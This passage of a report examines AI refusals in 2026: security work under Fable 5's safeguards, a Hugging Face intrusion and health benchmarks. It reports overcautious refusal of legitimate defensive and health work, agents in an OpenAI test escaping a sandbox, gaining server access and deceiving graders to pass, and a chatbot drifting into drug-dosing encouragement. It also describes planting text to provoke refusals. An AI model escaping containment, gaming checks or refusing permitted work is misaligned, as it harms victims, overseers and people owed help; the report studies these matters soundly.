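Campbell and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict which questions a model would refuse. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen refused question a higher risk score than a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A classifier that used only the presence of attack words and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, barely better than chance.

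This is consistent with the earlier result that attack words nearly tripled the refusal rate, since the words are rare. About 36 of the 291 refusals involved one, so checking for attack words would miss nearly nine in ten refusals.

Predicting refusals from the task gave an AUC of just 0.569, even though refusal rates ranged from zero to 43.8% across tasks. The tasks with high rates therefore probably made up a small part of the set. The 43.8% could come from 7 refusals out of 16 or from 70 out of 160, and the paper doesn't show which is closer.

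A third classifier used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings, and scored 0.827. Refused questions also clustered together. On average, 32.7% of a refused question's ten nearest neighbours were also refused, against 12.3% for an answered question. So refusals depend on the question as a whole, and a defender can't reliably avoid them by dropping the word "exploit".

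Campbell and colleagues interpret this as closeness to harmful content. That is plausible, but an embedding also reflects subject, length and style, and they accept that it is still unclear what the models respond to. The classifier also learned from the software's labels, so part of its success may come from recognising subjects on which even a good answer tends to include a phrase like "potentially malicious".

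In June 2026 the security veteran Matt Suiche told TechCrunch that asking Fable 5 for secure code got users downgraded to the weaker model, because the system classified the request as cybersecurity work instead of good engineering. "It seems to be keyword based," Suiche said, according to poweredbyai.app's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, a repost of the TechCrunch report. Anthropic's first detector uses activations, not keywords, but a detector that responds to a request's general subject would look much the same to a blocked user.

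### Fable 5 and the 5% of sessions

The best-known refusal figure of 2026, fewer than 5% of sessions for Fable 5, comes from Anthropic's launch page of 9 June and is based on "early data". The page went up on the day of the public release, so the data presumably came from testers and early customers.

Because the figure includes correct blocks, The Hacker News (2026) treats it as an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-positive rate. The figure also counts attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, and it predates July's stricter classifier.

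A 5% ceiling on the average block rate across all sessions doesn't limit the rate for security teams. If security work made up 2% of sessions, every one of those sessions could hit a block and the average could still stay under 5%.

Session length also matters, because a session counts once however many requests it contains. Suppose each request has a 1% chance of being blocked, independently of the others. A chat with three questions then has about a 3% chance of at least one block, and an agent that works through a hundred steps has a 63% chance, so two users of the same classifier could have completely different opinions of it.

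Independent testers found that the fallback rate depends heavily on the workload when they tried to benchmark Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists fallback rates that varied widely between benchmarks. The rate reached 100% on ProgramBench, so anyone who ran that benchmark on Fable 5 was in practice testing Opus 4.8.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, offers a reasonable defence of the 5%. It argues that an unrestricted Fable was never an option, so without the safeguards people would have had to use Opus all the time instead of 5% of the time. The post's author had rarely triggered the classifiers, except when trying to ask Fable about its own system card.

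This argument is convincing for most users, but less so for security teams, who gained the least from the new model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers send those tasks to Opus. A team whose request falls back to Opus is no worse off than if Fable 5 didn't exist. But a team whose security product has no fallback switched on is worse off, because it gets an error instead of an answer from Opus.

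### What changed with Fable 5.1 and 5.2

In benchmarks, models answered nearly every innocent forum question but refused up to 62% of safe technical tasks, so the real refusal rate in security work could fall anywhere in a wide range. Anthropic tried to test Fable 5.1 on work closer to what defenders do every day. It sampled users' cyber-related conversations with two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, which involved tasks such as secure coding, patching known flaws and containing an intruder. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5 had, but still more than the company's less capable models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

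This is the right kind of test, since the requests came from real users and nobody chose them to look suspicious. But it included only purely defensive sessions, so its count of blocks probably leaves out penetration testers' work and investigations that involved reproducing the attack.

Anthropic also changed its rules so that Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but not in compiled programs, the files that a computer runs. Anthropic reasons that attackers usually have only the compiled program, while defenders have the source. The change helps teams that check their own company's code more than those that check software their employer bought, because vendors seldom share the source. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin than it otherwise would have because the new model is better at attacks, and the company expects the classifiers to keep blocking some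 harmless work.

Training a model to refuse more attacks can also make it refuse more harmless requests, as adding a classifier can. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 on cyber-related requests in its coding agent, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but that test covers sensitive subjects of all kinds, so a low rate doesn't rule out over-refusal in security work.

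The safeguards measurably lower performance even outside security. Fable 5.1 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, are the same model with different safeguards, so any gap between their scores comes from the safeguards or from chance. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model works from a computer's command line. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) notes that an Anthropic footnote attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards, although paddo says the tasks have nothing to do with cybersecurity. On real cyber benchmarks, the classifiers fired so consistently that Anthropic treated Fable 5.1 as equivalent to Opus 4.8 instead of publishing separate results for it.

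A security team loses more from that equivalence with each release. Mythos 5.1 produced a working Firefox exploit in 98.0% of trials, nearly ten percentage points more than Mythos 5. Opus 4.8, which rarely produced one, still answered the blocked cyber requests when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.

Fable 5.2 brought the largest reported improvement so far. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, and about 55% fewer blocks overall. Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. Fable 5.1 had already cut cyber interventions by roughly 60% for some users. If both cuts applied to someone who hit ten cybersecurity blocks a week with Fable 5, that person would hit one or two with Fable 5.2.

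That would be a big change, but the figures count all blocks, so they would also fall if Anthropic permitted something it used to forbid, as it did with source code in September. The test also covered Anthropic's own products (its chat site, its coding agent and Cowork). Many security teams use the model through another company's product, where their experience may be different. Penetration testing and exploit writing remain blocked by design, so for people who do that work all day, the rate may have barely changed.

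A team that wants to know its own refusal rate will have to measure it. Cisco Talos advises organisations to monitor how often their models refuse and to plan around the result. Shared logs of refusals that record the task and the model would be more useful than another competition study.

### What practitioners reported in July

On 23 July 2026 TechCrunch published interviews with people who look for software flaws professionally. OODA Loop excerpts the report under its original headline, *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. The TechCrunch report is the English source for what Chris Anley of NCC Group said about confirming a flaw by exploiting it. SecurityLab, a Russian news site, summarises the rest of the interviews.

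Anley's argument matters for the refusal rate because a refusal at the last step can undo the help that came before it. Security teams use a controlled attack to learn what an intruder could do with a flaw and how urgently it needs repair. If a model helps find ten possible flaws but refuses to test any of them, the team can't confirm the flaws or decide which to fix first, even though a simple count would show that the model answered ten of twenty requests.

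The sharpest complaint came from an employee of a smartphone component maker without verified access, who said the model stopped work as soon as it recognised a security task, making it almost useless for finding vulnerabilities. Chris Thompson, who runs the security firm RemoteThreat, said that such policies push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as the GLM family, which they can use without a vendor's approval.

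Others had fewer complaints. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense, which keeps its search for flaws on local systems, said colleagues use the leading cloud models mostly for reverse engineering. An unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so the firm might keep that search in-house even if no model ever refused. Some researchers didn't regard the filters as a serious obstacle. They use AI to explain unfamiliar code or write a helper tool, and look for the vulnerability themselves.

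These are only a few people, and reporters tend to hear from those who are annoyed. Most of them also do offensive work, so the refusals they get are largely correct applications of the policy, not false positives. Their experience can't be generalized to analysts who read logs and patch servers.

Even vetted users complain that the same request gets different treatment on different days, which makes this complaint harder to dismiss. Some variation is normal, since models don't give identical answers every time and developers keep adjusting their safeguards. But the variation makes an average refusal rate less useful. If a model always refuses one kind of task, a team can plan to do that task another way. If it refuses one time in eight, unpredictably, the team needs an alternative ready for every task.

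## What happens when a model refuses during a live attack?

In the middle of a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download, asked leading American models to help work out what the intruder had done. They refused much of the work, so the company finished it with a Chinese model on its own machines. Hugging Face has described the episode in unusual detail, but nearly everything public about the refusals comes from the company itself.

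### The intrusion

The intruder turned out to be OpenAI, which was testing how well some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment meant to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Some of the models, working as agents, looked for the answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might store them. They escaped through an unknown flaw in the software that supplied the sandbox with packages, then used leaked access keys and malicious datasets to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

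Hugging Face later published a minute-by-minute reconstruction, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises. The first action came at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut the agents' network access. In between, the agents took about 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on Saturday 11 July. They reached five datasets containing test solutions. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

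Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files they had stored, and disclosed this the next day. OpenAI had run the models "with reduced cyber refusals" (OpenAI, 2026) and without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure their full ability. The models Hugging Face turned to for help still had all their safeguards.

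### What the models declined

The agents left a log of more than 17,000 events, far too many to read quickly by hand. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team used other AI agents to read all of it, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The team first tried frontier models (the most capable ones) through commercial APIs. This meant sending them large volumes of real attack commands, exploit payloads and traces of the channel the intruder used to control the machines, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

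The disclosure didn't name the models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the later reconstruction identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". According to noze's summary, the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one. Fable's fallback is also an Opus model, so it wouldn't have solved the investigators' problem.

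Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign cyber uses. Hugging Face was doing all three, so by Anthropic's standard these blocks were probably false positives. July's stricter classifier may have contributed, but Opus refused too, and Rob T. Lee had complained about blocked incident response before that classifier existed.

A more basic cause is that an investigator's logs are full of things Anthropic wants its classifiers to stop, such as commands for moving stolen data out of a network. A student in the cyber-defence competition could sometimes get an answer by describing a task differently, but an investigator can reword only the sentence or two around a log, because the log itself is the evidence.

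Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, raised a second worry in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). Sending malicious code to a hosted model during an incident risks "getting your account flagged", and the team could then lose access to the model for other work too. In its disclosure, the company mentions only blocked requests, so this may not have happened to Hugging Face.

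The episode quickly became political. David Sacks, who had defended the government's export controls on Fable 5 in June, wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. In June the complaint had been that Fable's safeguards were too easy to get around. Both complaints can be true. Amazon's researchers had got around the safeguards, and a month later the same safeguards stopped a victim from reading the log of a real attack.

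### The switch to GLM-5.2

The replacement was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, which Hugging Face ran on its own infrastructure. The model decoded the payloads, helped build a tool for reading the agents' traces, and worked out how the agents had scrambled their traffic. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets in them, and that the team found four times as many once it could unscramble the rest. Working out the scrambling may have been the model's most valuable contribution, because a stolen password that nobody finds may keep working after the intruder has gone.

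Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Some security teams would choose a local model for that reason alone. But Hugging Face tried the hosted models first, so the refusals seem to have caused the switch.

OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme of looser safeguards for vetted defenders. It announced this on 21 July, eight days after the agents' last action and five days after Hugging Face described its finished log analysis. The access also covers only OpenAI's models, and the models Hugging Face has named as refusing were Anthropic's. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argued on the SANS website that "an exception process is not a fallback". Lee advised testing a capable open-weight model before an emergency.

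### How much time did the refusals cost?

Hugging Face says its AI-assisted analysis did "in hours what would usually take days". This compares an investigation done by hand with one that used GLM-5.2, after the switch, so it doesn't measure the effect of the refusals. That would require a comparison with an investigation in which Opus and Fable had answered, and Hugging Face's disclosure gives no estimate of how long one would have taken.

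Other people make the plausible claim that refusals slow defenders down, but they don't measure the delay either. Cisco Talos cites the Hugging Face case to argue that safeguards delay incident response. Lee calls the "response friction" the part that every security chief will recognise first.

The dates set a rough limit on how much time the refusals took. The complete log can't have existed before the agents' last action on the afternoon of 13 July, and Hugging Face described the results of its analysis on 16 July. Unless the team had started earlier on a partial log, the refusals, the switch and the whole analysis happened within about three days, and the refusals can account for only part of that time.

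The harm done by the refusals depends largely on whether the agents were still inside when the models refused, which is unclear from the disclosure. If the team had already cut the agents off, the refusals delayed the clean-up but gave them no extra time. If it hadn't, even a short delay could have been damaging. On 11 July the agents took an average of 320 actions an hour. Most of their actions failed, but they went from running commands on a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours, according to OpenAI's technical report.

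Some of the damage had other causes. Lee writes that the team rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because the agents had left behind test code that looked just like real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). A better model might have distinguished some of the test code from real rootkits, but there's no evidence that it would have. Hugging Face also had ordinary security problems. Several of its systems detected the attack while it was happening, but nobody connected the alerts or raised their priority in time. A shared account with far too many privileges then gave access to several clusters at once. These failures probably did Hugging Face more harm than the refusals did.

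Hugging Face has an interest in how people interpret the story, since its business depends on open models and Delangue has campaigned against restricting them. Even so, it wrote that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI's findings give that position some support. When OpenAI ran its production safeguards on records of the attack, they flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested. OpenAI was testing its own product after the attack and knew what it should catch, so the result probably overstates how well the safeguards work. But the same kind of safeguard that hindered the investigators might have stopped the attack if it had been switched on.

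### A better-equipped victim than most

Few companies could have switched models as Hugging Face did. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Hugging Face used a version compressed to about four bits per parameter, which still needs at least 375 gigabytes of memory, more than ten times what a top gaming graphics card has. A company also needs people who can set the model up while an intruder may still be in its systems, and Hugging Face employs people who work with open models every day.

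A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether small organisations would be "flapping in the breeze" without a large server, or whether a much smaller model would do. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, with capacity left for forensic work. If so, many medium-sized businesses could run it, provided they bought and tested the machines before an attack, but a dental practice or a village school is unlikely to do either.

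During an attack, these organisations must either use a hosted model that may refuse or go without one. Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders facing a frontier model need comparable tools "within hours or even minutes". A victim that has to order hardware or apply for an exemption will usually take longer than that.

Hosted models can also become unavailable for reasons other than refusals. In October 2026 OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, disclosed a break-in at its Console service. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed keys belonging to 1.4% of users, who got notices about revoking them. Revoking a key locks out the thief, but it also disconnects any security tool that uses the same key until someone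 issues a new one, which is a problem during an incident.

### When the defender is an agent

At Hugging Face, people noticed the refusals and found another model. But AI agents increasingly do defensive work with nobody watching each step. Attacks by agents make this hard to avoid because they increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret", as Hugging Face's team writes in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. The company already used one set of models to sort its security alerts and another to read the log.

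A human analyst who gets a refusal can call a colleague or open a different tool. An automated system can do this only if its designer planned for refusals, which the designer may not have done. If a blocked request returns an error, as it does by default through Anthropic's API, a well-built system would stop and alert someone, but a badly built one might crash halfway through the log or skip the item and continue. If the model instead declines in words, a program built to process summaries might save the refusal as the summary and mark the item as done.

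The last of these is the most dangerous, because the final report looks complete. Hugging Face's reconstruction sorted the agents' actions into about 6,280 clusters. Suppose a defensive agent read them one at a time and the model refused 5%, leaving about 314 unread. Those clusters would matter far more than a random 5%, because refusals fall mostly on exploit payloads and attack commands, which show what the intruder did. The agent could therefore miss the attack despite reading 95% of the log.

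An agent that was allowed to search the log but not decode it would have found about a quarter of the scrambled secrets. If it had reported the search as finished, the security team might have replaced those and left the rest. Hugging Face's disclosure describes no such mistake, and the company began replacing secrets more widely as a precaution. The risk follows from how these systems work, but nobody knows how often such mistakes happen.

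Retrying after a refusal is also harder for an agent than for a person, who can start a fresh conversation. An agent usually keeps its history, including earlier refusals, and Yang and colleagues found that those refusals make a full answer less likely.

A designer could program the agent to reword its request until the model agrees. To the provider, this would look exactly like a jailbreak attempt, and it might get the account flagged. The attack on Hugging Face showed that persistence has other dangers. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that they used riskier methods the longer they worked. Of the tasks they discussed on an improvised message board, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A company that has just been attacked by persistent agents may not want to deploy similar ones itself.

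It's safer for the agent to stop and tell a person exactly what it couldn't read. This only works if the person is available, and the attack on Hugging Face was busiest on a Saturday. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week. A refusal during an investigation should probably trigger the same kind of alert.

### Could an attacker provoke a refusal?

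Defensive models read text that attackers have written, so an attacker could plant a passage in malware solely to make the defender's model refuse to examine it. The passage would only need to look dangerous enough to trigger a safeguard, whereas an ordinary prompt injection (instructions hidden in text a model reads) has to get the model to obey it.

The Hugging Face case shows that an attacker's text can have this effect, but it isn't evidence that anyone has caused it deliberately. Hugging Face attributes the blocks to ordinary attack material. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test and had no obvious reason to think about which model would later read their log.

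The closest evidence of intent comes from another part of OpenAI's investigation, which found that the models involved sometimes tried to deceive the automated graders that checked their work, including by printing text designed to mislead them. The models described these attempts openly in their reasoning. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate the records changed what its graders and monitors read. Agents do sometimes write text to influence other machines, then, but these agents were trying to get a passing grade, and a refusal would not have helped them.

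Planted text is therefore a realistic threat, but on this evidence it isn't an established criminal practice. A security vendor that says otherwise should be able to produce the malware. Researchers could then easily test it by giving a model the sample several times with the suspicious passage and several times without, and comparing how often the model refuses. Models refuse plenty of malware that contains no such text, so without this comparison nobody could tell whether the passage or the malware itself caused the refusal.

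The trick could also backfire. Harmless files seldom contain text that makes a model refuse to read them, so a refusal is a reason to look more closely. If a system sends every refused file to a human analyst, the trick would draw attention to what the attacker wanted to hide, though a system that skips refused files would let it through. Even where analysts check refused files, an attacker could flood them with so many that they stop looking.

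## How do refusals affect harm-reduction and health workers?

Harm reduction mostly concerns drugs, but it also applies to other risks that people won't or can't give up. *Harm reduction*, a guide from the HIV information service aidsmap, lists needle exchanges, drug checking, supervised rooms for taking drugs, and take-home naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Many places lack these services, so people look for advice elsewhere.

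Much of harm-reduction work is answering questions about doses, mixtures and timing, or about a friend who won't wake up. Questions about doses and mixtures look like requests for help with getting high, and in a sense they are, because someone who learns where to stop also learns how much to take.

Security questions call for caution because the person asking may want to harm others. Few people who ask about overdoses want to do that, but some may want to hurt themselves. A person planning suicide could use exactly the same words as an overdose-prevention worker to ask which drugs stop breathing.

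### Drug questions: few refusals, many wrong answers

*HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 2,160 harm-reduction questions. Most were yes-or-no questions about safety, such as whether to drive after taking a particular drug. Another 372 asked for a number, such as a dose or a duration, and 150 asked whether two drugs are safe to mix. The correct answers came from established harm-reduction sources, including TripSit's public chart of drug combinations.

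Open refusals were rare. Ten of the eleven models gave a usable answer to more than 95% of the questions. The exception, Google's Gemma 3 27B, returned mostly blank text when asked for a number. Some of the other missing answers weren't refusals either, because models got stuck in a loop or ignored the required format.

But a model can answer every question and still be useless to a worker if it warns against safe and unsafe things alike. OpenBio-70B, a medical model, answered "no" to nearly all the yes-or-no questions. When the right answer was "yes", it said so only 15.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 did far better but also leaned towards caution. The published percentages imply that it wrongly said "no" about 174 times and wrongly said "yes" about 23 times.

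Wrong answers are more worrying than refusals, because they may lead someone to stop looking, while a person who is refused at least knows the question is still open. Accuracy on questions that asked for a number often fell below 60%, even when the researchers allowed a margin of error. In their main example, o3-mini recommended a ketamine dose a third above the threshold in the reference answer, though the reference gives that threshold as a minimum, so the two don't strictly conflict. o4-mini failed more clearly when it rated opioids with ketamine as low risk under careful medical supervision. TripSit rates the mixture as dangerous because someone who passes out may choke on vomit.

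When Wang and colleagues gave the models relevant passages from harm-reduction sources, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions rose from 88% to 93%. Severe underestimates of the risks of mixing substances disappeared, though milder ones became more common. The researchers had also told the models that the questions were about harm reduction and specified the form of the answers. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot the same question without those instructions may get more refusals.

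A smaller Australian study, *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* (Choo, Smith and colleagues, 2026), did find refusals. In July 2025, the researchers asked four models twelve questions, mostly about wheel filters, which are small filters that remove particles and bacteria from a drug mixture before someone injects it. People who inject crushed tablets get fewer infections when they use them. The researchers scored the answers out of 60 against advice from harm-reduction services. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87% and ChatGPT-4o 77%, but a version of DeepSeek R1 built on Meta's Llama scored 22% and Llama 4 scored 18%.

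Both low scorers refused to answer the first question, which asked how to use a wheel filter. The researchers entered the questions one after another. If they did so in a single conversation, that refusal may have made the later answers worse, as Yang and colleagues found with security questions. The scores also mix refusals with mistakes. In answer to another question, DeepSeek's model wrongly discouraged using any filter as unsafe, advice that could lead to an infection. ChatGPT-4o didn't refuse any questions, but it recommended a syringe too small for many dissolved tablets.

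People in security often switch to open-weight models when they get refusals. Switching isn't a reliable solution for a drug service, because the models that refused here were open-weight. A drug service is also less likely than a security firm to have someone who can set up such a model.

Other tests report much higher refusal rates, but their questions are less closely related to the work that harm-reduction and health workers do. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of questions about controlled substances, while a Mistral model tried to answer them all. For *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated 31,920 supposedly harmless health prompts and tested 30 models. GPT-5 refused 60% of the hardest prompts about drugs and 77% of the hardest about self-harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused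 69% and 58% respectively, and Qwen-Max refused almost none of either.

These rates are high partly because a prompt counted as hard only if at least ten of the same 30 models had refused it. Judging from the percentages, the hard set has only 75 prompts about drugs and 71 about self-harm. Some of the prompts are hard to understand. One asks for "a scheme for reframing dermoscopy hues" to support an "illusory melanocytic story", which seems to mean making pictures of a mole support a false diagnosis. Fifteen models refused it, which seems reasonable.

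None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, and none records how often outreach workers get refusals. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a review from April 2026, reports no known studies that evaluated language models as dedicated harm-reduction tools within addiction care. The practitioners and advocates interviewed by journalists seem to worry more about bad advice than about refusals. In Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?*, Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs says that chatbots can draw conclusions too general for one person's situation, and that somebody should check their replies.

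### The death of Sam Nelson

The same article describes a case where ChatGPT failed in both ways. In November 2023, Sam Nelson, an 18-year-old Californian, asked it how much kratom, a plant-based drug, would give a strong high. Nelson wrote that there was little information online and that the aim was to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT refused and suggested talking to a health care professional.

Nelson kept using ChatGPT for homework, computer problems and questions about drugs. Over the next 18 months, according to chat logs that Nelson's mother gave to the news site SFGate, ChatGPT gradually went from refusing the drug questions to giving dosing advice and then encouragement. At one point it recommended doubling a dose of cough syrup for stronger hallucinations. In May 2025, Nelson died of an overdose of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, hours after discussing that combination with ChatGPT.

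People can cite this case to argue for stricter safeguards or for better answers. A model that had kept refusing would not have encouraged Nelson. But the first refusal didn't stop the drug use or lead Nelson to a professional, and it left a question about avoiding an overdose unanswered. A harm-reduction worker would have explained the risk of mixing drugs that slow breathing without encouraging Nelson to take them.

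### Suicide prevention

The best recent data on refusals in health work concern suicide. In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues tested five models for *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026). They asked each model 30 questions, 100 times each in the company's own app and 100 times each through the API, which gave 30,000 replies. Thirteen clinicians had rated how dangerous it would be to answer each question directly. The table shows how often, out of 100 tries, the apps gave a direct answer to five questions that a person in distress, a friend or a prevention worker might reasonably ask.

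| Question about | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice for one's own suicidal thoughts | 95 | 100 | 91 | 0 | 90 |
| Recommendations for someone with suicidal thoughts | 96 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 92 |
| The best online resources | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 98 |
| Helping a suicidal friend | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The most common method in the United States | 75 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 11 |

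Grok could score zero and still give people some information, because the researchers classed a reply as direct if it offered advice or a crisis line, and as indirect if it declined to help and only pointed to a website. But a person who asks for help and reads "I cannot help" may not ask again. Cantor and colleagues warn that refusing to engage can itself do harm.

Grok answered both requests for advice directly every time through the API, so the refusals seem to come from controls in the app, not from the model. A crisis service that builds its own tool on an API may therefore get fewer refusals, but it also loses protection. On the questions the clinicians rated most dangerous, 24.8% of API replies were direct, compared with 4.6% in the apps, though the Gemini app still answered one of these questions directly 83 times out of 100.

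Chatbots can also answer directly but poorly. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026) cites a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice, and suggests that developers may have overcorrected towards caution. Another review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), describes a test in which GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, regardless of urgency. Such answers don't help a clinician decide whom to see first.

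Models also miss danger when people don't state it openly. *Between Help and Harm* (2026) found that they often gave neutral or even instructional answers to indirect questions from people who might be in crisis. An earlier version of Grok was especially prone to this, adding a brief warning to instructions someone could act on. So a chatbot can turn away a person who asks openly for help and assist one who hides the reason for asking, which is close to the reverse of what a crisis worker would want.

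### Sexual health

Refusals seem to matter less in sexual health, although researchers have hardly measured them. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about sexually transmitted infections to GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. One question was whether teenagers can get tested without their parents knowing. Two specialists rated the replies, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi each had a median accuracy of 5 out of 5. Those scores make frequent refusals by these two models unlikely, but the study didn't count refusals.

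An older Australian study gives a better idea of how restricting a chatbot affects its answers. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* (Latt, Aung and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots built on GPT-3.5 on real questions from a Melbourne clinic's phone line. Two of the bots had the same instructions and clinic information, but the researchers allowed one of them to answer only from that material. That bot couldn't answer 24 of the 192 questions that nurses had answered correctly.

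Experts rated 97.9% of the restricted bot's replies acceptably safe, compared with 96.4% of the other bot's. But they judged only 69.3% of the restricted bot's replies correct, compared with 85.2% of the other's. The bots ran on different platforms, so the restriction may not explain the whole gap, and the model is now very old. Even so, the clinic would have given up many correct answers for a small gain in safety by using the restricted bot.

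### Fable 5's biology safeguards

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones about health. This may explain why the model refused ordinary anatomy and pharmacology exam questions on medical benchmarks.

Anthropic wanted to prevent a catastrophe. In its own assessments, it found that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. The company also argues that dangerous work can look like ordinary research. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes, which a frontier model could speed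 up.

The threshold formula shows why such a danger leads to so many blocks. If helping a malicious person did a million times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one, it would be worth blocking any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious. This makes sense for questions about growing a pathogen but little sense for questions about a blood test, because refusing to explain a potassium level averts almost no harm even if the person asking is a terrorist. Anthropic blocked such questions, though it didn't regard them as dangerous, because it preferred a broad classifier to a later launch, as it did in security. It estimates that this avoided a delay of weeks or months.

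Anthropic replaced the classifier on 7 August. The classifier learns from Anthropic's "constitution", a set of written rules about what to block and allow. The company rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and produced new training data from the revised rules. It then retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's testing across its products, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

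Users can now expect far fewer interruptions when they ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results or biology lessons, and Anthropic says healthcare professionals will get more help with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, now Opus 5. Anthropic accepts that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and it plans to offer researchers verified access.

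Toxicology is an awkward item on that list for harm-reduction workers because an overdose is a poisoning. Anthropic's announcement doesn't make clear whether a nurse's question about a mixed overdose counts as clinical work or as toxicology. It also gives no starting rate, so a clinic can't use the 85% reduction to work out how many blocks remain. A nurse who used to be blocked twenty times a week might now be blocked three times, but the average may not apply to nurses.

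At launch, Opus 4.8 took over the questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. This may matter little to a clinician, because a slightly weaker model can probably explain a lab result just as well. Biology researchers have had a harder time. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, the task stayed the same while the target changed from a harmless human protein to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. On the leaderboard of Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, Opus 4.8 refused 57% of the harmless requests. A researcher could therefore have been blocked by Fable 5's safeguards and then refused by the fallback.

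The leaderboard also suggests that developers can make models refuse obviously dangerous requests without refusing many harmless ones. Nine models refused at least 95% of a separate set of clearly dangerous requests, but their refusal rates on harmless ones ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. However, there were only fifteen dangerous requests, and they were meant to be recognisable. Anthropic is more worried about skilled people who disguise what they want, and this test doesn't measure how well a precise classifier would stop them.

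### What the client does next

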